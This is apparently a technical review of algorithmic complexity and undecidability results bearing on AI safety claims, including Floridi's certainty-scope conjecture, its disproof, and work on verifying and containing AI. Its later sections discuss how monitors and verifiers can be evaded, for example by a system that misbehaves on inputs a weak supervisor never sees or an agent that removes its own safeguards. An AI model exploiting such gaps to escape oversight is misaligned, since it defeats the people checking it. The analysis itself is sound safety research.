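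However, the search is usually intractable. There are about 2⁶¹ programs of up to 60 bits, and a computer testing a billion per second would need 73 years to try them all. The cipher file also has low time-bounded complexity if the time limit is long enough to run the cipher, but finding the short program would require finding a 128-bit key. Related measures for observers with limited computation avoid some of these difficulties, but they depend on the observer.

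Given a string, an algorithm can produce a short list of programs that includes one nearly as short as the shortest program that prints the string. Vitányi reviews methods whose lists grow with the square of the string's length. *Linear list-approximation for short programs* (2013) uses random choices to reduce the list to n programs for a string of n bits. With high probability, one of them prints the string and exceeds the length of the shortest program by at most a constant multiple of log n. But the algorithm doesn't identify that program. Finding it would require running the candidates, and nothing limits how long they take. A short candidate that is still running might yet print the string. The list leaves a modest number of possible values for K, but a threshold claim usually requires ruling some of them out.

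### Solomonoff's prior M

Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with the string x when its program is generated by coin tosses. It equals Σ 2^−|p|, where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the number of bits the machine has read by the time it has printed x. If there were only two such programs, of 10 and 12 bits, M(x) would be 1/1024 + 1/4096, or about 0.12 per cent.

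M is attractive because its predictions converge to the correct ones on data from any computable probability distribution, as Leike and Hutter recall. If a predictor that knew the distribution would make E errors, M makes at most about E plus a multiple of √E.

Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that M is incomputable. Suppose an algorithm computes M. We can use it to build a sequence one bit at a time, writing 0 if M gives the next bit a probability above ½ of being 1, and 1 otherwise. M gives each bit we write a probability of at most ½, so it gives the first t bits together a probability of at most 2^−t. But a program that runs this procedure has a fixed length, say 5,000 bits, so by the definition of M, every initial part of the sequence has a probability of at least 2^−5000. These bounds contradict each other once t exceeds 5,000.

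The same construction works against any computable predictor that outputs its probabilities as exact fractions. A program that contains a copy of the predictor can always print the bit with the lower predicted probability, or either bit if there is a tie. The resulting sequence is computable, but every bit that the predictor rates as likelier is wrong. No computable predictor can therefore match M's guarantee for all computable sources. A computable predictor of an AI system's behaviour may still do very well on systems that were not built to contradict its predictions.

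M has several variants, partly because its probabilities don't add up to 1. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more, so the probabilities of the string continuing with 0 and with 1 add up to less than the probability of the string so far. A second version rescales M at each step to remove this gap. A third ignores all programs with finite output, and a fourth rescales the third. The table gives Leike and Hutter's results.

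| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation, given a string |
|---|---|---|
| M | lower semicomputable | limit computable, semicomputable from neither side |
| M, rescaled | limit computable, semicomputable from neither side | limit computable, semicomputable from neither side |
| M without finite-output programs | not limit computable on some universal machines | not limit computable on some universal machines |
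| M without finite-output programs, rescaled | not limit computable on some universal machines | not limit computable on some universal machines |

The last two versions are harder because they depend on whether a program will print symbols forever. Watching a program can show that it has printed its thousandth symbol, but not that it will always print another.

### What M can confirm about a risk

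Suppose we use M to judge the probability that a system's record of behaviour will include a harmful event. To confirm that this probability exceeds t, we run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that print a harmful record. If the probability is above t, the total eventually passes t, which proves the claim.

To confirm that the probability is below t, we could try adding up the probabilities of the harmless records. If their total passes 1 − t, less than t remains for harm. This sometimes works, but it may fail because some programs never print a decisive record, and in general we can't distinguish them from programs that will print a harmful one later. The weight of these silent programs stays in the upper bound forever, so the bound may not fall to the true value.

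Conditioning on observations makes the probability of harm harder to bound. The conditional probability is the weight of programs that fit the observations and lead to harm, divided by the weight of all programs that fit the observations. Both weights rise as the computation finds more programs, so the ratio can move in either direction. For example, the weights might begin at 3 and 100 units, which gives 3 per cent. Finding harmless programs worth 200 units lowers the estimate to 1 per cent, and then finding harmful programs worth 60 units raises it to 17.5 per cent. In general, therefore, a computation can confirm neither that the probability is above a threshold t nor that it is below t. This case matters in practice because real assessments almost always condition on evidence. Calculable Bayesian bounds on harm need a computable prior in place of M.

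Decisions based on such a prior are even harder to compute. AIXI is an idealised agent that uses such a prior to weigh all environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that it is not even limit computable. One reason is that it is hard to establish when two actions have exactly the same value. A version that only has to come within a small margin of the best expected reward is limit computable, so allowing a margin helps here, as it does for threshold claims.

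Researchers also disagree about whether language models approximate prediction with M. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) says in its title that they do not. The answer makes little difference for threshold claims, because the definition of M guarantees only that a text's probability under M is at least its probability under the language model times 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of a program that contains the model. For a 16-gigabyte model, L is about 128 billion, which makes this lower bound useless.

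### Estimates from small Turing machines

Let m(x), which is closely related to M, be the probability that a universal prefix machine fed with coin tosses prints exactly x and stops. Leonid Levin's coding theorem equates the prefix complexity of x with −log₂ m(x), up to a constant. This suggests a way to estimate K for strings too short for a compressor. In the Coding Theorem Method, Zenil and colleagues run enormous numbers of small Turing machines, count how often each string appears, and take the negative logarithm of its frequency.

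One experiment used all machines with three states and two symbols, of which there are 15,059,072 in its numbering. The string 00000 had a frequency of 0.0000969 and 00101 had a frequency of 0.0000233, which gives complexity estimates of 13.3 and 15.4 bits. The order agrees with intuition, since 00000 looks simpler. But both estimates are well above the five bits needed to write out either string, so their absolute size depends heavily on the method's conventions.

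Vitányi objects to the constant in the coding theorem. The proof uses a complicated decoding machine, and the constant has to cover the machine's description, which he expects to take far more than 100 bits. The experiments concern complexities of perhaps 20 bits or less, so the constant may be far larger than the complexities themselves. He also points out that the theory requires an optimal machine, and that a universal machine need not be optimal. For example, a machine that accepts only programs with every part written twice can still compute anything computable, but it doubles the complexity of every string. He concludes that the method is suggestive but nobody can prove it correct as it stands.

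Zenil replies that the method was never claimed to control the constant or use an optimal machine. It rests on the empirical finding that Turing machines, cellular automata and tag systems, three very different models of computation, rank short strings similarly, especially the frequent ones. Compressors also have overheads, and Zenil says they can't handle strings shorter than 1,000 bits effectively.

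Vitányi's objection is decisive against using these estimates for threshold claims. If nobody knows the constant, an estimate of 15 bits is neither an upper nor a lower bound on K for an agreed machine. Zenil's evidence gives some reason to trust claims that one short string is simpler than another, which is what many of his applications need. If the search finds a small machine that prints the string, a description of that machine also certifies an upper bound without relying on the unknown constant, and anyone can run the machine to check it.

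For longer strings, the Block Decomposition Method cuts the string into short blocks, adds up the estimates for each distinct block, and adds a small term for each block's repetitions. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) reports that the method does better than entropy on objects such as the digits of π, but performs like entropy when it loses accuracy. The method would do no better than a compressor on the cipher file, because short blocks of cipher output look like short blocks of coin tosses. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) extends the method so that blocks can share program code, which shortens the total description. Finding the best way to share code is NP-hard, so for large objects a user will probably have to settle for a good arrangement.

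### Bounds that depend on a known source

The coin-toss argument gave a lower bound on K because we knew the string's source, and it extends to other known sources. Suppose a process produces each string x with probability p(x). Arithmetic coding describes x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, so K(x) is at most about that plus the length of a program for p. For most strings the process produces, −log₂ p(x) is nearly a lower bound too. If the prefix complexity K(x) is more than k bits below −log₂ p(x), then p(x) is less than 2^−k times 2^−K(x). The sum of 2^−K(x) over all strings is at most 1, so the process produces such a string with probability below 2^−k, which for k = 20 is again less than one in a million.

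Usually we know only that the source belongs to some class of models. Vitányi describes a 2014 paper that covers this case, *A safe approximation for Kolmogorov complexity*, by Bloem and colleagues. They construct a computable estimate of K for sources in a given class and show that the probability of an error larger than k bits falls exponentially as k grows. Vitányi considers this a proper approach, unlike the Coding Theorem Method, but notes that the paper doesn't work out the analysis for concrete classes of models.

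The guarantee holds only if the source is in the assumed class. Someone who mistook the gigabyte of cipher output for coin tosses would report, with 99.9999 per cent confidence, that its complexity is at least 8 billion bits minus 20, when the true value is below about 80,000 bits. If the cipher is secure, no practical test of the file would reveal the mistake, so evidence for the assumed source has to come from outside the file, such as a record of its creation.

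## A worked case: the conjectured trade-off between certainty and scope

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to propose that no AI system can be provably free of error and also handle a wide range of inputs and outputs. If this were true, a regulator could reject some safety claims without running any tests. In August, Immediato (2025), in *Epistemic Trade-Off*, argued that nobody could use the conjecture or even settle whether it is true. In December, Immediato (2025), in *No Universal Hyperbola*, published a disproof.

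### What Floridi proposed

Floridi starts by contrasting two kinds of AI. Symbolic systems apply explicit rules, and people can prove their outputs correct, but only for inputs already written in a formal language. Generative models accept photographs or ordinary prose and produce poems or working code, but their developers can offer only statistical evidence that the outputs are right. One of his examples compares Coq, the proof checker that verified the fifth Busy Beaver value, with AlphaCode, a DeepMind model that writes programs for many kinds of problem. A program verified in Coq provably meets its specification, whereas someone has to test or review what AlphaCode writes. People had long suspected that breadth and proof exclude each other, and Floridi wanted to state this precisely enough to prove or refute.

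Floridi defines two quantities for a system M that turns inputs from a set I into outputs from a set O. Certainty, C, is one minus the worst-case error. If a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time on most questions but 30 per cent of the time on its hardest one, C is 0.7. Scope, S, is K(I) + K(O), where K(I) is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of all the inputs and K(O) is the equivalent for the outputs. He intends S to measure the breadth of the system's domain, so a calculator for single digits should have a low S and GPT-4 a high one.

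The conjecture is that there is a constant k, the same for every system, such that

C(M) · S(M) ≤ k

for every "sufficiently expressive" system M. A perfect system (C = 1) could then have a scope of at most k. Any system with a scope above k would make errors that no amount of training or engineering could remove.

This is the corrected form of the inequality, which first appeared as 1 − C·S ≥ k. The original does not fit those consequences. Under the usual order of operations, it limits the scope of a perfect system to 1 − k rather than k. Read as (1 − C)·S ≥ k, it rules out all perfect systems, even the calculator, because the left side is zero when C is 1. Floridi credits Alberto Messina with pointing out mistakes in the published formulation, and the journal *Philosophy & Technology* printed a correction the same year. Immediato uses the corrected version, in which k lies between 0 and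 1.

Floridi cites four bodies of research in support, but none of them implies the inequality:

- In symbolic AI, a more expressive logical language makes general reasoning slower or even undecidable. But a slow answer can still be correct.
- The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning algorithm beats all others across every conceivable task. But no real system has to perform every conceivable task.
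- The halting problem and similar results show that no verifier works for all programs. They don't prevent someone from proving a particular program correct, however broad it is.
- The theory of "probably approximately correct" learning shows that a learner with more possible answers to choose from needs more examples. This makes a low error rate expensive rather than impossible, and it concerns average error, not worst-case error.

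Together these results support the weaker claim that guarantees tend to be harder to obtain for broad systems. Floridi leaves open whether his inequality is a theorem or just a regularity among the systems people build, though in a footnote he guesses that it is a regularity.

He recommends building a small verified core into a broad unverified system, since complete proofs are possible only in tightly bounded settings. A self-driving car, for example, might combine a verified braking controller with a neural network that interprets the camera images. If a benchmark shows broad, human-level competence and almost perfect accuracy, he suspects that the tasks are narrower than they look or that the accuracy would not hold in the worst case. He would rather have evaluators report coverage and confidence together. He argues that a rule demanding "no accidents" on open roads assumes a way around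 the conjecture, so its supporters have the burden of proof. A more realistic rule would accept some rate of error and require the developer to measure and manage it.

The advice on benchmarks is sound whether or not the conjecture is true, because an average score over test questions is weak evidence of performance on the worst input. The argument about the burden of proof does depend on the conjecture.

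### Immediato's objections of August 2025

Immediato's main objection is that K is incomputable, so an engineer cannot audit any measure built on it. He adds that estimates from file compression vary with the method and the context. This is largely right, but confirming that a particular system obeys C·S ≤ k is easier than showing that it breaks the inequality. An assessor can confirm it with upper bounds on C and S. One input on which the system often fails gives an upper bound on C, and any written description of the two sets gives an upper bound on S. To show a violation, the assessor needs lower bounds on both. A lower bound on C requires a proof about every input, and Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs of large lower bounds on K.

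A finite computation can often confirm that a system obeys the inequality, but this would not help an engineer much, because a system can obey it simply by being unreliable. Floridi also says only that k should be small, which leaves engineers without a specific threshold to guide a design.

The other objection, from Immediato, is that certainty and scope depend on the people who supervise a system and the conditions in which it runs, as well as on the machine. He also argues that they change over time, whereas the inequality is static. Floridi's own example of the car supports him. The braking controller may be provably correct for every signal it receives, but the proof covers only the controller. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, the controller correctly does nothing and the car hits the pedestrian. However, this objection doesn't refute the conjecture, because M could stand for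 the whole car, or for a model together with its human reviewer. Including the reviewer does make C much harder to establish, since the worst case then includes the reviewer's worst performance.

One of Immediato's premises is false. In a footnote, he contrasts K with "Bayesian-optimal reasoning" and algorithmic probability, which he says "already provide computable mechanisms" for managing uncertainty. But algorithmic probability, also called the universal prior, is incomputable, like K. Its conditional probabilities, which predictions require, are even harder to bound than K, so replacing K with algorithmic probability would not improve auditability. His comparison does hold for Bayesian reasoning when someone supplies a finite list of hypotheses with computable probabilities.

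Immediato also claimed in August that the inequality cannot be "proven or disproven". His own later work shows that this was wrong.

### The disproof

Immediato had to fill some gaps in the conjecture before he could test it. He assumes that I and O are finite and not empty, and he fixes a computable way of writing any finite set as a binary string, so that K(I) has a definite meaning. Floridi does not specify whether K is plain or prefix complexity, so Immediato gives a separate argument for each.

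For prefix complexity, he shows that S has a minimum of two bits. On a prefix machine, no program may be the beginning of another. The empty program, which has no bits, is the beginning of every program, so a machine that accepted it could accept no others and would not be universal. Every string therefore has a complexity of at least 1 bit, and S, the sum of two complexities, is at least 2. If a system is right at least half the time on its worst input, C is at least ½ and C·S is at least 1, which is more than any k below 1. A working pocket calculator therefore violates the inequality, although Floridi uses calculators to illustrate how a narrow system can be certain.

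This argument is valid, but it depends on how S is scaled relative to k. If k could be 1,000, a minimum of two bits would not refute the conjecture. Immediato points out that S is measured in bits while k is a pure number, and says that his proof does not depend on how S is normalised. The two-bit minimum does depend on it. In megabits the minimum is only 0.000002, and a k of 0.5 would allow a perfect system to have a scope of half a million bits. The two-bit argument therefore refutes the conjecture as published but not the general idea that the product of certainty and scope has an upper limit.

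The argument for plain complexity does refute that idea. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given value, but there are infinitely many possible output sets, so their complexity has no upper limit. Immediato picks one complex enough to push S above k. He chooses any specification for it and has the system follow that specification exactly by looking up each answer in a table. The system never makes a mistake, so C is 1 and C·S is greater than k.

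He states this result for k between 0 and 1, but the construction works for any finite k. Suppose k is a million and we toss a coin two million times, record the results as a string r, and build a machine that accepts only the input 0 and prints r. Its specification is "print r", which it always meets. As the previous section showed, the chance that r can be shortened by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. The machine's scope is therefore almost certainly about two million bits, which makes C·S about twice k. A larger k would only require more coin tosses, and changing the unit for S would not rule out such counterexamples. The same machine also works for prefix complexity, because only finitely many strings have a prefix complexity below any given value.

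Immediato calls his counterexample "constructive", which is only partly true when k is large. Because of Chaitin's theorem, nobody could prove that the complexity of the finished string r exceeds a million, even though it almost certainly does.

One argument uses only the fact that K is never below 1, and the other uses only the fact that K has no upper limit. Neither requires calculating K for any system. Mathematicians can prove general facts like these about an incomputable function, so a claim that involves such a function may still be provable or refutable.

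### Whether "sufficiently expressive" leaves a way out

Floridi could reply that a machine with one input and one output is not "sufficiently expressive". He uses the phrase to exclude "trivial computational devices with extremely restricted domains", but gives no test for it. Immediato answers that a definition strict enough to exclude his finite systems would also exclude the finite systems that motivated the conjecture, such as calculators. That is a fair point, but Floridi might still find a definition that excludes lookup tables and keeps more interesting rule-based systems.

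A small change to the counterexample makes such a definition hard to find. Take any system that counts as expressive and has a certainty above zero. Add one new input, a password, to which the system replies with a long record of coin tosses, and extend the specification to require this reply. The system can still do everything it did before, and its worst-case error is the same. But its outputs now include the random string, so with enough coin tosses we can make S large enough for C·S to exceed k. To save the conjecture, Floridi would need a definition that admits the original system but excludes the version with the password. Otherwise, the conjecture could hold only if every expressive system had a certainty of exactly zero.

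If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, its probability of error on each input is either 0 or 1, so a single mistake anywhere reduces its certainty, C, to 0. For such systems, the conjecture means that every sufficiently expressive system with a scope above k makes at least one mistake. This is close to Floridi's original intuition, and it is probably true of every chatbot. But if "sufficiently expressive" means "too complicated to be perfect", the claim is true by definition and gives a regulator no information.

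Until someone supplies an independent definition, the conjecture is not evidence against a developer's claim of perfect performance. A regulator can still ask the developer for a proof, as with any other worst-case claim.

### Why K does not measure breadth

Even if the inequality had survived, S would not have measured what Floridi wanted. The set of all binary strings of up to a million bits has 2^1,000,001 − 1 members, but a program of a line or two can list them all, so the set's complexity is tiny. A set whose only member is the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. By Floridi's measure, a system that accepts only that record has a far wider scope than a system that accepts every string in the first set.

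K measures how hard a set is to describe, and a set can be hard to describe because it is arbitrary. Suppose a system accepts all 1,048,576 inputs of 20 bits, and its developer blocks about half of them by tossing a coin for each. The system now accepts fewer inputs, but K(I) has risen from perhaps a few hundred bits to about a million, because a description of the set has to record every toss. Adding a long, irregular list of forbidden prompts to a chatbot may also increase its scope as measured by K, although most people would say the chatbot had become narrower.

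Under this definition, S also does not depend on what the system does. A program that repeats whatever the user types can have the same sets of possible inputs and outputs as a chatbot, and therefore the same S. It is also provably correct if its specification is to repeat the input. A weak language model and a strong one likewise have the same scope if they share a vocabulary and the same limits on prompt and answer length.

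Floridi may have had a different set in mind, such as all the prompts a person could sensibly write. That set might well have high complexity, because describing it would require describing human language and interests. But nobody can write the set down, so nobody could calculate even an upper bound on its complexity.

### What certainty requires

The definition of C has problems unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity. It requires a specification that gives the correct output for every input. Floridi's examples of what a broad system might produce include poems, protein folds and executable code. A laboratory can check a predicted fold against the protein's real shape, and a programmer can specify at least part of what code should do, but there is no correct poem. Immediato (2025), in *Philosophy of the Machines*, similarly distinguishes creative work, where people judge outputs by taste or interpretation,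 from code, legal compliance and medical diagnosis, which need valid outputs.

Allowing several correct outputs for each input would easily repair the mathematics. It would cover translation, where many versions are acceptable, but someone would still have to decide which outputs are acceptable for every possible request. Without that decision, a model's certainty is undefined, which is different from being low or incomputable. Floridi's definitions therefore don't imply that a model that writes poetry must have a high error rate.

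Floridi also uses C for two things. His formula refers to the system's actual worst-case error, but he describes C as the tightest *provable* bound on that error and says that C = 1 entails a formal guarantee. If two companies run identical copies of a program that never makes a mistake, and only one company has a proof of this, both copies have a certainty of 1 under the formula, but only the copy with the proof does under the description. A safety claim needs to distinguish the actual error from the provable bound, because a developer can show a regulator only the proof.

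Finally, C distinguishes poorly between imperfect systems. A deterministic model that fails on one prompt in a trillion has a certainty of 0, as does one that fails on every prompt. A worst-case measure is appropriate where a single failure would be intolerable, but it gives almost all general chatbots the same score.

### Shannon entropy as a replacement for K

Shannon entropy is a natural candidate to replace Kolmogorov complexity in the definition of scope. Scope would then depend on how widely the inputs and outputs are spread over the possibilities. Entropy can be computed if the probabilities are known. An assessor who has only a sample of users' prompts has to estimate it, and the true value could be much higher than the estimate if the sample misses rare prompts.

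Entropy is a better measure of breadth. If all strings of exactly a million bits are equally likely, the entropy is a million bits, and if only one string can occur, it is zero. But entropy depends on how people use a system as well as on what the system can do. If 99 per cent of a chatbot's users ask about the weather, its inputs have low entropy, even if it could answer questions on any subject. A camera pointed at random static also supplies more entropy than one pointed at a street, though the street is harder to interpret.

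The inequality would still fail with this change. A program that copies a million random bits is perfectly accurate, so C is 1, and its inputs and outputs each have an entropy of a million bits. The product is two million, and longer inputs would make it exceed any finite k. This counterexample is simpler than Immediato's because anyone can calculate the entropy. The program is as trivial as his lookup table, so the phrase "sufficiently expressive" could exclude it too, but the password argument also works here if the new replies are numerous and users request them often.

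### Epistemic Gain

Immediato's own alternative does not try to measure breadth or worst-case error. He calls it Epistemic Gain and defines it as

G = Δ·F − (η·H + ζ)

where every term on the right lies between 0 and 1. F is the saving in time or cost that a forecast promises from using AI. Δ reduces this saving according to how well the system suits the field. H is the human effort of checking the outputs and overseeing their ethical consequences, η is the difficulty of that oversight, and ζ stands for friction, such as staff resistance or poorly prepared procedures. G can therefore range from −2 to 1.

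Suppose a company expects its programmers to save 40 per cent of their time, so F is 0.4. If Δ is 0.8, η is 0.5, H is 0.2 and ζ is 0.1, then G is 0.32 − (0.10 + 0.10), or 0.12, a net benefit of 12 per cent. If another assessor judged the friction, ζ, to be 0.25 rather than 0.1, G would be −0.03, a net loss.

*AI Epistemic Gain*, a forum post by Immediato, describes the measure as computable. The formula is, since it takes only two multiplications and two subtractions once the five numbers are available. But he gives no procedure for determining Δ, η or ζ for a real organisation. His essay *Philosophy of the Machines* says that η needs careful quantification and, more accurately, calls the model "a thinking scaffold, not a ready-made metric". Its case study is a simulation, so it illustrates the arithmetic but does not show that different assessors would agree on the ratings. The obstacle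 is a missing definition, which more computing power or data would not supply.

It is also unclear whether G is an epistemic measure. It expresses how much of a promised benefit remains after accounting for oversight and friction. It includes neither a probability of harm nor an error rate, so a system that saves a lot of work but very occasionally kills someone could score well. The problem is worse if H records the effort that people actually spend on oversight, because a company could then raise its G by checking less. Immediato describes H as the effort that the work requires. That would avoid this second problem, but someone would then have to decide how much checking is enough, which a safety claim was supposed to establish.

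Immediato (2026), in *Epistemic Gain in M–Space*, proposes G as an indicator of when an organisation should expand, improve or pause its use of AI. He treats G > 0 as necessary but not sufficient for sustainable expansion, so a positive value would not establish that a system is safe. He also adds a description of the machine's state that changes over time, which addresses his complaint that Floridi's inequality was static.

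The article also conjectures a law of diminishing returns, under which each upgrade adds less value than the one before until upgrades start to reduce value. The formula does not imply this, even if the forecast benefits and the costs both rise with scale, as Immediato assumes. For three successively larger systems, the benefit Δ·F might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and the total cost 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Then G rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and then to 0.40, so the second upgrade adds five times as much as the first. Finding out whether returns diminish in practice would require measurements of real deployments, which would first require an agreed way to rate Δ, η and ζ.

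## Claims about everything a system might do

A developer may want to claim that an AI agent will never delete a file without permission, whatever instructions it receives and however long it runs. Without limits on the inputs and running time, this claim covers infinitely many situations. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can check such claims for all programs. But a developer has to verify only one system and can choose how to build it, so the theorem doesn't support the conclusion, which several authors have drawn from it, that nobody can verify or contain advanced AI.

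### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input. "Never outputs a password" is semantic, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because it depends on how the code is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

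The proof uses the halting problem. Let P be the property, and let E be a program that runs forever on every input. Assume that E lacks P. (If E has P, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Since P is non-trivial, some program Q has it. Take any program R and any input w, and write a program N. On any input y, N first runs R on w and ignores the result, and then runs Q on y. If R halts on w, N gives the same outputs as Q and therefore has P. If R doesn't halt on w, N never finishes running R, so it behaves like E and lacks P. An algorithm that decided P could therefore decide whether R halts on w by examining N. No algorithm can do this for every R and w, so no algorithm decides P.

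The theorem rules out a checker that always stops with a correct yes or no. A checker can still answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown" and be right whenever it gives one of the first two answers. It may give a definite answer for many programs, but it can't do so for all of them.

An algorithm can also check the code itself. For example, it can easily confirm that a program contains no command that could delete a file. This test is a conservative surrogate for checking what the program will do. Any program that passes cannot delete a file, but a program can fail because it contains the command, even if it never runs it.

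### Applications to AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can block every program that would harm people and let all others run. The proof uses a program that carries out an arbitrary computation and then performs a harmful action. This program does harm only if the computation halts, so an algorithm that always judged correctly would solve the halting problem.

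To apply this result to a superintelligence, they assume that the machine can run any program on any input and that its programming language includes a harmful action. Under this assumption, no algorithm can decide for every input whether this one machine will do harm. But a safety claim would usually be about whether any input leads to harm, and under the same assumption one does, because someone could give the machine a program that consists only of the harmful action. A developer could therefore reject such a machine without a verifier.

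Alfonseca and colleagues also say that, in practice, people will have to accept a small but positive rate of error when judging whether a machine is harmful. A controller can avoid the dangerous error, letting a harmful program run, by blocking every program that it can't show to be harmless. This would contain the machine, but it would also block some harmless programs, so the controller would not be the exact one that the theorem rules out.

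In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) considers an agent that alternates between acting and perceiving. A rulebook sorts every possible history of actions and perceptions into good and bad. Jilk uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether its history will always be good. The proof needs at least one program that follows the rules, which his conditions don't quite guarantee. For example, a rulebook that requires the agent to predict each coin toss correctly meets his conditions, although no agent can follow it. The theorem still holds for any rulebook that some programs follow and others break, which should include any useful rulebook.

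Developers who hope to use an AI system as the verifier face a proven limit. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025; also at FORC 2026) shows that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if every answer it gives is right, though it may reply "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

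Suppose a system A always replies and gives the same reply to the same question. Let G be a program that asks A whether G always stops. If A replies "yes", G runs forever, and if A replies anything else, G stops at once. If A is accurate, it cannot reply "yes", because G would then run forever. So G stops. People who assume that A is accurate can prove this, but A can never give the correct answer. The developer could train a new version of A to handle G, but the same construction would produce another program that the new version can't handle. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to harmful behaviour and to systems that give approximate probabilities instead of firm answers.

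They also apply it to problems that an algorithm can always solve. For any time limit T, they construct a program. Assuming A is accurate, a short proof shows that this program will still be running after T steps. Yet A has to output "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. An accurate verifier can therefore miss an answer that has a short proof, even when the problem is decidable.

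These results concern programs built to defeat a particular verifier, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the verifier could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. Their definition of human-level reasoning is also demanding, since a system fails it by leaving a single problem unsolved. A developer who wants to verify one system can use an accurate verifier that sometimes returns "don't know", as long as it returns a definite answer for that system.

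*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) relies mainly on an informal argument. Trust in a proof depends on trust in whoever or whatever checked it, and that checker needs checking too, without end. Yampolskiy concludes that AI is unverifiable. But the same regress applies to a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, so it doesn't show that AI is a special case. He also accepts that further checking can keep raising our confidence. In practice, the regress is less worrying if the last checker is small and many people have examined it.

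### Soundness, completeness and tractability

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines several of these limits into a trilemma. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, complete if it certifies every safe system, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. According to Agarwal, no verifier can have all three properties. This follows from Rice's theorem for systems that can run any program. For ordinary neural networks, it follows from the difficulty of exact verification if P differs from NP, as most complexity theorists believe.

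Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the trilemma remains even for finite computers and environments. He uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. No algorithm can therefore certify every safety property that holds on all finite hardware. An algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds in a single finite environment, but he argues that the worst cases are at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most experts think that some of those problems have no fast solution.

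Agarwal shows with examples that a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. Reluplex, the algorithm that verified small neural networks for aircraft, is sound and complete but may take exponential time. Programs that only calculate bounds can be sound and fast, but they fail to certify some safe systems. A program that certifies every system is complete and fast, but it is worthless because it also certifies the unsafe ones.

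A safety claim needs soundness more than the other two. If a sound verifier certifies that a system has a property, the system has it, even if the verifier would fail to certify many other safe systems. Incompleteness may force a developer to redesign a safe system, but it doesn't cause anyone to release an unsafe one.

Agarwal also argues that a fast verifier can't be both sound and complete because it can test only finitely many inputs. The example is a classifier that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests outside the range from 0.04 to 0.06 can't distinguish an aligned classifier with θ = 0.04 from a misaligned one with θ = 0.06. But anyone with the classifier's code can read θ, so the argument applies only to verifiers that see a system's outputs but not its code or weights. The trilemma doesn't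 depend on this argument, because the other results already imply that no verifier has all three properties.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof that a system is safe today may not apply after the system changes its own code. Gumbau Mezquita models such changes as a fixed rule that turns each program into a successor. He proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same safety status (safe or unsafe).

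The proof assumes that a successor's behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour, not on how that program is written. It also assumes that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. "Has the same safety status as its successor" is then a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies.

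This theorem is correct, but it doesn't support the stronger corollary Gumbau Mezquita draws from it, that no algorithm can decide whether a system's next version will be safe even if we know the current version is safe. An example from his own paper refutes the corollary. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and its successor never answers on any input except 0. The successor is therefore always unsafe, so if we know the original is safe, an algorithm can predict that the next version will be unsafe and always be right. The undecidable question in this example is whether the original is safe.

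The corollary's conclusion holds for some other rules. Suppose the successor treats the original's answer on input 0 as the number of a program in a list. On input y, the successor gives an answer only if that program is still running after y steps. The successor therefore answers on every input only if the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts. So the difficulty of predicting the next version depends on how the system is allowed to change.

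An agent can keep learning new skills while a fixed filter blocks every command to delete a file. If the agent can't alter or bypass the filter, one proof about the filter covers every later version of the agent. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, but he accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid his theorem. He regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. For many products this sacrifice would be small, since few users need an agent that can remove its own safeguards.

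He also argues that using one AI to supervise another doesn't help, because an adequate supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises. In his model, a weaker supervisor sees the system's behaviour on only a limited set of inputs, so the system can misbehave on the others. But a supervisor that can analyse the code doesn't have this limitation. For example, if the code shows that a program ignores its input, a single run is enough to establish what it does on every input.

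### From all programs to one system

A particular program may be verifiable even though no algorithm can verify all programs. To find the fifth Busy Beaver value, mathematicians proved that millions of particular machines never halt, although no algorithm solves the halting problem. Even Jilk, who wants people to stop using words like "guarantee" about the safety of general AI, says that his theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular agent. His example is an agent that never acts, which is easy to verify if the rules permit inaction.

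The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge made this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), soon after Alfonseca and colleagues' paper appeared. The response compares programs with mathematical statements. No procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have also proved that an operating system was implemented correctly, a far more complicated task than verifying a program that prints one line and stops.

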